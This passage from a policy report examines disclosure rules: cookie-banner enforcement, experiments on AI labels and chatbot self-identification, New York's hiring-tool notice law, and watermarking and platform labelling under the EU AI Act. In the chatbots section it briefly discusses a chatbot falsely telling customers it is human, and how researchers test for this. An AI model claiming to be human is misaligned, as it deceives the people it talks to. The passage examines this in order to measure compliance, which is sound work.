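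The French sequence deserves more weight than the correlation between countries, which can arise in other ways. A country where people care about privacy is likely to have both a regulator that writes guidance and companies that follow it. The correlation also has large exceptions. Denmark had the highest share of banners with a reject option in 2024, at 61%, with 15 recorded cases and no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with no cases and no guidance. Dimova and colleagues suggest that countries with inactive regulators benefit from action elsewhere. If so, comparing them with countries that have active regulators understates the effect of enforcement, because banners improve in both groups.

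Part of the change may also have a technical explanation. Rossi and Hemont (2023) looked at 90 banners on the most visited sites in France in 2020 and found that every one treated silence as consent. A year later, many more asked for a clear yes. The improvement coincided with both regulators' sanctions and a new version of the technical standard the banners ran on.

### What changed for French visitors

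The CNIL also tracked the 1,000 most popular websites in France between January 2021 and August 2022, recording the third-party cookies they set before the visitor made any choice. The share of sites setting more than six fell from 24% to 12%, and the share setting none rose from 20% to 29%, so most sites were still setting at least one. The CNIL had no comparison group, and some third-party cookies are lawful without consent. Companies can also switch to tracking methods that a cookie count would miss, such as the identifier that Fnac's app sent to an outside server.

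More people now say they generally refuse cookies. In a survey IFOP (2020) ran for the CNIL at the end of 2019, 22% said so. By June 2022 the figure was 39%, and in a survey by a different polling company in December 2024 it was 37%. Du Marais sees a clear turning point after the recommendation and the first sanctions. Self-reports about banners are unreliable, but the increase is consistent with the French experiment by Bielova and colleagues, in which far more people refused when the refuse button was on the first screen.

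Refusals probably rose because refusing had become easier, rather than because the French had turned against advertising. In the same surveys, the share willing to accept cookies for targeted advertising rose from 44% to 52% between 2019 and 2022, even as refusals increased.

Understanding improved less. In June 2022, 52% of respondents said they knew exactly what had changed in the rules, up from 44% in November 2020. But 68% still thought websites gave too little information, or none, about the companies using their data. Only 32% found it sufficient, up eight points from 2019. A regulator can check remotely whether a button exists, but it has to ask visitors to find out whether they understand the text behind it.

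### A thousand British websites

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, started with the 100 most popular sites and wrote to 53 of them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In January 2025 the ICO (2025) said that it had assessed the top 200, raised concerns with 134, and would extend the work to the top 1,000. It checked whether a site:

- set advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen;
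- made rejecting them as easy as accepting them;
- set them even though the visitor had not consented.

The ICO (2025) reported that by December, 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed their most recent test and 21 were still failing. Of the 979, 415 had passed without intervention and 564 had failed at first. The regulator wrote to the sites that failed, opened investigations where letters did not work, and sent 17 preliminary enforcement notices, the step before a formal order.

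This is stronger evidence than the French measurements, because the regulator tested each site, contacted the ones that failed and tested them again. Of the 585 sites that initially failed, 564 (about 96%) later passed. Some would no doubt have improved anyway, and nobody can tell how many without a comparison group that received no letters. But most probably wouldn't have fixed their banners in the same short period on their own.

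The results also show that enforcement can reduce hidden tracking. Bouhoula and colleagues had found that sites, especially popular ones, often ignored refusals. Two of the British regulator's three checks concerned what a site did with cookies, so a site could not pass just by adding a button. The British results aren't exactly comparable with the earlier findings, because the checks covered only advertising cookies. The checks also didn't measure whether visitors understood the banner, and the regulator was assessing its own enforcement.

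The ICO worries that some sites will go back to their old practices once they think nobody is looking, and it plans to keep testing. The list is also a manageable size, at a thousand sites. Those sites reach about 80% of British internet users over 14, but small shops and local newspapers outside the list have received no letter.

### Putting pressure on the suppliers

A regulator could save work by dealing with the suppliers of consent banners, since many websites buy them ready-made. In Dimova and colleagues' sample, the share of sites using a consent management platform rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024, and three companies accounted for about 60% of that market. A better default from any of them could reach thousands of sites at once.

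Suppliers have shown little sign of making such changes unprompted. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners and 49% of OneTrust's had a reject option, compared with 13% for a free tool called Cookies Consent and 27% for banners that websites had built themselves. Reject buttons did not spread quickly to nearly all the suppliers' customers, as they should have if the suppliers had responded to the French fines by changing their products. Banners improved at a similar pace on sites with and without a supplier, so Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners made most of the changes. This is unsurprising, because regulators had mostly threatened the owners. Suppliers also compete partly on how much consent their banners obtain, and some sell tools for testing which design obtains the most.

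The British regulator spoke to the banner suppliers serving nearly 80% of the top 500 websites, and says they made significant changes so that their banners comply by default. These changes may account for some of the 564 repaired sites, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the letters.

A supplier can make its default banner lawful, but a website can usually change the default, and the reject button stops tracking only if the website has connected its advertising scripts to the banner. Regulators would also need a clearer legal basis for holding suppliers responsible when a website's banner breaks the law. Dimova and colleagues want suppliers and websites to share that responsibility, which would give suppliers a reason to stop offering designs that no website may lawfully use.

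## What do people do when told that AI is involved?

People who learn that AI made a picture or wrote an article usually believe it slightly less. They also lose some trust in a colleague or company that admits to using AI, and customers may buy far less when they know a caller is a machine. But labeling a political argument as AI-written seems to barely reduce how much it persuades people. Most of these findings come from surveys in which people saw a label once or a few times, so they describe people's first reactions to AI labels much better than their reactions after seeing a thousand.

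### Noticing the label and learning the source

Even in experiments, some people overlook the label. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post, usually with a small banner below the picture. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had missed the banner at first glance, even though they had only one post to look at.

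Readers may also fail to remember where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs had a credit and some AI images had a label. When asked later, participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. The labels did little to correct these mistakes.

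Telling people directly who wrote a text works much better. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message arguing for a policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written every message, but participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing at all. Across the two groups given an author, over nine in ten participants believed what they were told. Among those told nothing, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

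Readers believed the false label almost as often as the true one. Of those told that the author was human, 89.3% believed it, compared with 94.6% of those told that it was an AI. People who can't judge the source for themselves rely on the label, so a dishonest publisher can mislead them with a false one.

### Belief in labelled content

Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on posts with pictures that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-made and misleading. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). That would move the middle person among 100 viewers, ranked from least to most convinced, to about 44th place. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and also warned that the picture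 could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

An AI label also lowers belief in true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed Americans 16 true and false headlines written by journalists or ChatGPT. The AI label lowered the average of accuracy and willingness-to-share ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered it by 9.33 points. The AI label's effect was similar whether the headlines were true or false, and whether humans or ChatGPT had written them.

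A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, helps to explain this. Some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated". The label had no detectable effect on those told it meant that AI had polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings among those told it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about as much among those given no definition. Readers apparently assume the most extreme use of AI unless told otherwise.

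Three more studies found effects in the same direction. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of the British public, so its result is easier to generalise than those from volunteer panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested German Instagram users with both real and AI-made pictures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) combined real and AI-made pictures with true and false claims.

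| Study | Participants | Effect of an "AI-generated" label |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | About 2,000 Americans, 2023 | Ratings of headlines fell by 2.7 points out of 100 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 3,223 Americans, 2023 | Belief in misleading posts fell by 0.14 standard deviations |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults, 2024 | Perceived accuracy of an article fell by 4.1% of the scale |
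| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 Germans, 2025 | Belief that the pictured event happened fell by 9 points out of 100, or 0.27 standard deviations |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the EU and US | People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI pictures, up from 82.1% |

These effects are modest. In the last row, the labels changed the judgement in about three cases out of a hundred, partly because most people had already rejected the false claims. A platform that wants people to disbelieve a fake would do better to say that it is false, as Altay and Gilardi recommend. Article 50 of the AI Act requires only the weaker statement that AI made or altered the content.

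### Sharing and other engagement

Labels affect what people share even less than what they believe. In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain AI label had no detectable effect on whether participants said they would share, like or comment on the post. People share posts because they are funny or about a favourite celebrity, and a label doesn't change that.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI content in social media feeds, cites an experiment in which labels did not significantly change the engagement people reported. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media, cites two 2026 papers that found engagement can decline when content is labelled. If it does, creators who depend on views have a reason not to label their work.

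### Persuasion

Gallegos and colleagues asked participants to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. Few people held firm views on the four policies, which included letting colleges pay student athletes. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

A study can produce a null result because it is too small to detect a real effect, but the statistical margin here is fairly narrow. At the edge of that margin, the label would have reduced support by 1.73 points, about 18% of the message's effect. So the label could have weakened the message somewhat, but it almost certainly did not neutralise it.

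Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that an AI label made readers slightly less interested in learning about basic income but did not change how much they supported it.

Some earlier work seems to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But Gallegos and colleagues measured whether opinions changed, not how people rated the arguments. Someone can rate an argument poorly because a machine wrote it and still end up agreeing with it.

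It is unclear whether a label should weaken persuasion. A reader who finds an argument sound has no obvious reason to reject it because of who or what wrote it, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in these messages. The result is more worrying for mass influence campaigns, where the harm comes from one group flooding a debate with arguments that seem to come from many people. Labels would show that AI was involved in such a campaign, but each message might persuade about as well as it would without one.

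### Trust in whoever used the AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on trust in people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI, and trust fell in every experiment. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

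Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked the result. In the headline experiment, a definition limiting AI's role did remove the effect, but that experiment measured how people judged the text, not the person who used AI. A client can accept that a report is accurate and still think less of the consultant for using AI to help with it.

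*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann's follow-up to those experiments, attributes the loss of trust to the fact that people expect human effort. Someone who discloses AI use seems to depart from normal practice, to be less committed to the job, and to produce work that is less their own. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a personnel manager who shortlists candidates with ChatGPT. The tool may make her faster and more objective, but colleagues may suspect that she is avoiding the judgement they expect from her.

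In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. A company therefore can't avoid losing trust by explaining that the law required the disclosure. A company that expects to be caught is still better off disclosing, but others have a reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply if the organisation enforces its rule strictly.

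In the study by Adena and colleagues, readers who thought a news outlet's picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. They also rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount. The researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, so some readers may have suspected the picture because they already disliked the outlet. Labels slightly reduced the penalty for suspected AI use, which is a modest argument for labelling.

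The stated reason for using AI also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* cites work by Li and Lu in which readers reacted better to an AI news image when the outlet said it protected someone's privacy than when it said the image saved money. They still trusted the outlet less than if it had used a photograph.

### Chatbots that identify themselves

In the best-known test of chatbot disclosure, a company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019, *Machines versus Humans*). A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. On those figures, a chatbot that disclosed itself sold about a fifth less than an inexperienced worker (4 × 0.203 ≈ 0.81).

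Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The calls followed a rigid script, and chatbots have improved greatly since 2019, so the 80% figure is a poor estimate of what a company would lose today.

A newer field experiment found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied 11,000 truck drivers contacted by a Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the response rate by about 11%. The drivers presumably had more to gain from the call than people receiving an unexpected sales pitch. Growing familiarity with chatbots may also explain the smaller effect, since Luo and colleagues found a weaker one among customers with AI experience. Two studies with different outcomes can't show which explanation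 is right.

These field experiments are the clearest evidence that people hear an AI notice, understand it and behave differently as a result. The experiments also show that an effective notice can cost a company money.

Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the bot later in the call reduced the loss of sales. But a company in the EU can't wait, because Article 50 requires disclosure no later than the start of the first interaction. A policy brief from Universidade Católica Portuguesa (2025) advises companies to disclose before the conversation and then give the bot humour, emojis and a personal manner. This may preserve sales, but it could also make customers forget that they are talking to a bot.

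### Implied authenticity

The idea of implied authenticity, the mistaken belief that unlabelled content is genuine, comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe the others slightly more, which they called the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that this increase was about a third the size of the warnings' own effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the increase persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy.

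It can be reasonable to trust a picture more because it has no AI label. Suppose 40 out of 100 pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 30 of them. Only 10 of the 70 unlabelled pictures are then AI-made, or 14%, so a viewer should trust them more than before. But if the platform labels only four, 36 of the 96 unlabelled pictures are AI-made, or 38%, and a missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is real. The mistake is to assume that the platform labels most AI content when it doesn't.

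Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some pictures changes how much people believe the unlabelled ones. Participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, three of those six carried a label. Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the pictures that carried it by 0.091, about five times as much.

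Part of that increase was an improvement, because belief in real photographs rose by 0.024. Belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The study had too few participants to show whether the two increases really differ.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of AI pictures a platform must label to reduce average belief in them. If it labels a share *p*, the average change in belief is −0.091*p* + 0.019(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is about 17%. If the platform labels fewer than that, labelling would make people believe AI pictures more on average. With the lower estimate of 0.011 instead of 0.019, the threshold is about 11%. Both calculations assume that the effect on unlabelled pictures stays the same when labels are rare, although it might well shrink.

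Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect on headlines and found none, even when only half the AI headlines had a label. The results may differ because people have long treated photographs as evidence in a way they don't treat headlines. Or the effect may be so small that not every experiment detects it.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a related problem that complete labelling would not solve. Participants in the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. For example, an old photograph of a flood, posted as if it showed yesterday's storm, needs no AI label, and viewers who have learned to look for one may take its absence as a sign that the story is true.

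### Reminders in companion chatbots

New York and California require some AI companions to remind users repeatedly that they are talking to an AI. The argument for this is that one sentence at the start isn't enough to counter the effect of hours of affectionate conversation. A user, especially a child, may know that the companion is software but forget it while chatting, and a reminder also gives them a chance to stop. The interval between reminders limits how many people benefit. Under New York's three-hour rule, someone who chats for two hours every evening sees only the opening notice.

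One objection is that many users already know they are talking to an AI and, as Calo's evidence suggests, respond to it as if it were a person anyway. A reminder won't weaken a user's attachment if that attachment doesn't depend on believing the AI is human. It could also hurt someone who turned to a chatbot at a bad moment because they had no one else, since they might read "I am not a person" as confirmation that they are alone.

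The experiments on other kinds of disclosure offer only indirect evidence, and their results are mixed. Customers in Luo's study became curt once they knew the caller was a machine. But participants in the study by Gallegos and colleagues found a message just as persuasive when they knew an AI had written it. Both groups had only one brief encounter with an unfamiliar AI. Neither study shows how a reminder affects someone who has talked to the same companion for months, or whether a reminder every three hours works better than one every hour.

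A good trial would randomly vary how often users see reminders and follow them for several weeks. It would need to measure distress, time spent with the companion and contact with other people. Asking users whether they know the companion is an AI would not be enough, since many would answer correctly before seeing any reminder.

### Repeated exposure

Researchers know very little about how quickly people get used to AI labels. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant one post with an unfamiliar label, a design they say can't measure the effect of repetition. They cite research on other labels suggesting that labels may become less beneficial as people see more of them. Wang and colleagues also showed one article once, and they list repeated labelling as a question for future work. Irfan predicts that people will scroll past AI labels, which may be right, but he offers no measurements.

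Some experiments did show each participant several labels, up to eight in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment and three in the German study. The labels still had an effect on average, but each session lasted only about six to ten minutes. Unlike someone scrolling through a feed, participants also had to judge every headline or picture, which gave them a reason to read the label.

The closest long-term evidence is still the decline in attention to security warnings that Vance and colleagues measured. People may well get used to AI labels faster, because they are less intrusive and usually less urgent, but that is an inference from a different kind of message and is too uncertain to quantify.

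A weaker reaction to labels would not by itself prove habituation, because people may also learn that AI content is less suspect than they had assumed. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. By a rough calculation from their results, this reduced the label's effect from about 0.24 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale. Those participants had seen no more labels than the others, so habituation can't explain the difference. But familiarity with AI doesn't always weaken the reaction. Schilke and Reimann found that even people who often used AI themselves lost trust in others who disclosed using it.

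To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check both whether people still see the label and whether they still react to it. Eye tracking or a surprise question about the last post could show whether they see it. Platforms could run such tests on a much larger scale by varying how many labels different users see over several months.

### When a label lowers trust in accurate content

Lower trust counts as success only if it brings people's beliefs closer to the facts. If unreviewed AI articles contain more errors than articles by journalists, readers should trust the AI articles somewhat less, even the accurate ones, because readers can't know in advance which those are.

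The headline experiments suggest that people often apply this caution too widely because they assume that AI did everything. The EU's rules may make that assumption more accurate than it was in the experiments. Article 50 exempts public-interest texts that an editor has reviewed and takes responsibility for, so a label on a public-interest text should usually mean that nobody checked it properly, and some suspicion would be reasonable. That holds only if publishers don't also label reviewed articles out of caution.

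If a newspaper illustrates a true report about a flood with a labelled AI image, readers should stop treating the image as evidence, but they have no new reason to doubt the flood. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* argues that labels may lead people to confuse these two judgements. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels do have this effect. Participants who saw them were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures.

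The same study measured how well people could separate true claims from false ones, on a scale where zero means they can't do it at all. The score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The labels helped people reject AI-illustrated falsehoods, but they caused other mistakes that slightly outweighed this benefit.

This result depends on how many posts with AI pictures are true. The researchers could not find enough true ones, so they took misleading posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. If true posts with AI pictures are rare in real feeds, labels would do less damage than in the experiment. But the researchers searched fact-checking sites, which mostly collect falsehoods. True stories with AI illustrations are also probably becoming more common as publishers use the technology. If they are, a label that people read as "false" will mislead them more often, even if every label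 is correct.

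## Do companies give the AI notices they owe?

Some companies give the AI notices they owe, but nobody knows what share do, because outsiders seldom know which companies owe one. Websites store tracking cookies in the visitor's browser, so a crawler can count them and establish that a site needed a banner. AI use often leaves no such trace. If an article about vaccines has no AI label, a journalist may have written it, an editor may have approved text written by an AI system, or the site may have published AI text that nobody checked. A reader can't tell these cases apart, and only the third breaches Article 50.

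The most detailed evidence comes from New York City, which has enforced a notice rule for hiring software since July 2023. Research on image generators and social media platforms is also useful, but much of it concerns notices that companies had promised or regulators had recommended, not ones the law required.

### What New York's hiring law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must:

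- have an independent auditor test it for bias at least once a year;
- publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it started using the tool;
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that the tool will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it will consider;
- explain what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request.

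The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In the city's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it.

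Applicants can easily miss the notice. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows employers to post it in the jobs section of their website instead of in the advertisement or an email. The notice does not have to mention a particular position, so an employer can post one general notice and start using the tool ten business days later.

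Applicants who do read the notice can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can usually refuse, and they must then accept the tool or not apply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that employers have to offer an alternative only where another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could in theory cost about $547,500 (365 × $1,500).

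### Who decides whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose two banks buy the same software for scoring CVs. One bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on experience and a written test. The other gives all three equal weight. Only the first bank must commission an audit and notify applicants, although the software may be leading both banks to reject the same people.

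Applicants can't see these weights, and many employers have probably never written any down. The employer makes the judgement itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it. An employer that doesn't want to publish an audit can therefore give the score less weight, or just describe its hiring process in a way that puts the tool outside the law's scope.

### The search for notices

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for notices and audit reports from 391 employers. Most were firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a determined applicant might.

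| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit report and a notice. An employer that publishes an audit report has presumably accepted that the law covers it, so the seven with a report but no visible notice look more suspicious than the hundreds with neither. But some of the seven weren't hiring in the city at the time, and others may have notified applicants by email.

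Even the published documents were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without success. Employers had put the documents in website footers, careers FAQs and downloadable PDFs, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Some apparent notices were statements that the company did *not* use automated tools. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't apply to its software.

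Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Most of the tools may really have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that, before their study began, took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

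Withholding a bad result can make financial sense, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine. The employers whose applicants most need the information therefore have the strongest reason to withhold it.

### Why a missing notice does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no notice and can't tell whether the employer owed one. The employer may have an innocent reason, such as not using a hiring tool, using one that falls outside the law, or sending the notice by email after people applied. It may also have never heard of the law, be using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Or it may have published everything on a page that nobody can find.

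The 3% of employers with a notice is not a compliance rate, because the search can't show how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law. If only 20 did, the 13 notices would mean that 65% complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 6.5%. Bouhoula and colleagues could calculate a compliance rate for cookie banners because they knew which websites set tracking cookies.

The researchers emailed the employers, but the replies did not settle the matter. Only 26 employers answered, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. That employer shows no notice, but the law changed how it hires. This change may have had more effect than a notice, which hardly any applicant would have read.

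### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints, and few arrived. When the state's auditors rang the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their consultancy offers help with bias audits, so stricter enforcement would suit it.)

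A better hotline would solve only part of the problem. According to the city's FAQ, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool. Applicants who never received a notice will rarely know these details or even suspect that software rejected them, which makes it hard for them to report the breach.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the data and about the independence of the people who had audited the companies. The department's review did not cover employers that had published nothing, because it chose all 32 companies from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published something.

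In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because a department that waits for complaints, and doesn't receive most of them, would see little evidence either way. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were rare or to develop ways of finding breaches without them.

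Wright and colleagues think the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's office thinks proactive enforcement is allowed. The text at least partly supports the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation even if no one has complained. But it contains no specific right to inspect an employer's software.

The department may now become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, and it advises companies to list their hiring tools and customer service chatbots before the department asks. Unlike a search of an employer's website, a subpoena could reveal how much weight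 the employer gives to a score.

### Image generators

Researchers can avoid the problem of null compliance by making the AI content themselves. If they ask an image generator for a picture, they know AI made it and can check the file for a mark.

Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators. They judged watermarking adequate in 19 (38%) and deepfake labelling adequate in four (8%). The EU's duties would not apply until August 2026, more than a year later, so these figures are not compliance rates. They show how much companies were doing before EU law required it, and how far the industry still had to go.

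The 8% should also be read with care because Article 50 makes deployers responsible for labelling deepfakes. A generator that adds no visible label may therefore be lawful, as long as its files contain the machine-readable mark.

Some of the best-known services now mark their files. *Drowning in AI Slop*, the study of labelling on social media, checked a set of AI-made pictures and videos in 2026. Files from Grok, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, ChatGPT and Runway all contained metadata in C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Gemini's video also had a visible watermark, but ChatGPT's picture did not, so a viewer without special software would have seen no sign that AI had made it.

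These results are hard to compare with the 38% because the newer check covered only a few files, mostly from prominent companies, while the 2025 study covered 50 generators. Less prominent generators may have changed little, and a person who wants an unmarked fake has good reason to choose one of them.

### Social media platforms

A marked file helps ordinary viewers only if the platform reads the mark and displays a label. In the EU, the obligation to do so comes mostly from the platform's own promises, so a missing label on a holiday video may break the platform's policy without breaking the AI Act.

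*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) compares what the platforms promise. Nine of them, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for the signals that generators leave in files. Pinterest says it also uses software that recognises AI pictures without such a signal. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube tell users they can't remove an AI label, but only Pinterest and Vimeo describe a way to appeal against a mistaken one. If another platform labels a photographer's real picture as AI, the photographer may have no obvious remedy.

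A platform's written policy is poor evidence of what it does in practice. Researchers uploaded their marked files to four platforms (only videos to YouTube) and checked for labels 24 hours later. Their paper, *Drowning in AI Slop*, criticises the platforms. The design is sound because the researchers knew which files were AI-made and which signals each contained. A platform that leaves a C2PA file unlabelled can't blame the difficulty of recognising AI content by eye.

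Many labels depend on the uploader. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes how platforms ask users to declare AI content, for example with a switch on the upload screen. Honest users will probably do so if they notice the switch, but someone posting a fake speech by a politician will leave it off. YouTube now also labels AI videos automatically (Constantin, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, 2026), so it relies less on its users' honesty than it did.

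Labels can also disappear after being added. The European Commission's election guidelines for large platforms recommend, but don't require, that a label stay on a post when other users share it on the same platform. This doesn't help once somebody downloads a video and posts it on another service.

### Chatbots

Anyone can open a company's chat window and check for a notice, but a missing notice doesn't prove a violation, because the tester may be talking to a human employee, who doesn't need one. Asking "Are you a person?" does not resolve this, since a chatbot could falsely answer yes.

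Researchers can instead test the underlying model. They can instruct it to play a customer service agent called Emma, ask whether she is human, and count every yes as a false answer. They then know that an AI is replying, but they learn only how the model behaves under their instructions, and a shop may give it different ones. The shop may also display "AI assistant" above the chat, which gives customers the notice even if Emma claims to be human.

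A chatbot that always admits to being AI when asked can still breach Article 50, which requires the information by the start of the first exchange. Many customers will never think to ask. Honest answers matter more under Utah's law, where most businesses must disclose their AI only when clearly asked. A useful survey would therefore record separately whether a notice appeared, whether the chatbot answered truthfully, and how the researchers knew it was a chatbot. To confirm that it was one, they would usually need the company's help or a regulator's powers.

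### The first four months of Article 50

By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 50. There was also little evidence of how many websites and chatbots complied. The lack of cases is weak evidence about compliance either way, because the rules had applied for only four months and the grace period for marking had only just ended. Cookie enforcement also started slowly.

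B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet named a national authority to supervise the rules. A Dane who suspected that a company was passing off a chatbot as a person had no national supervisor to complain to, although they had a right to know. It is unclear how many other member states were in the same position.

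The main published sign of companies' intentions is the list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI content. The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November. Of the 266, 103 had signed Section 1, on machine-readable marks, and 219 had signed Section 2, on visible labels, so 56 had signed both.

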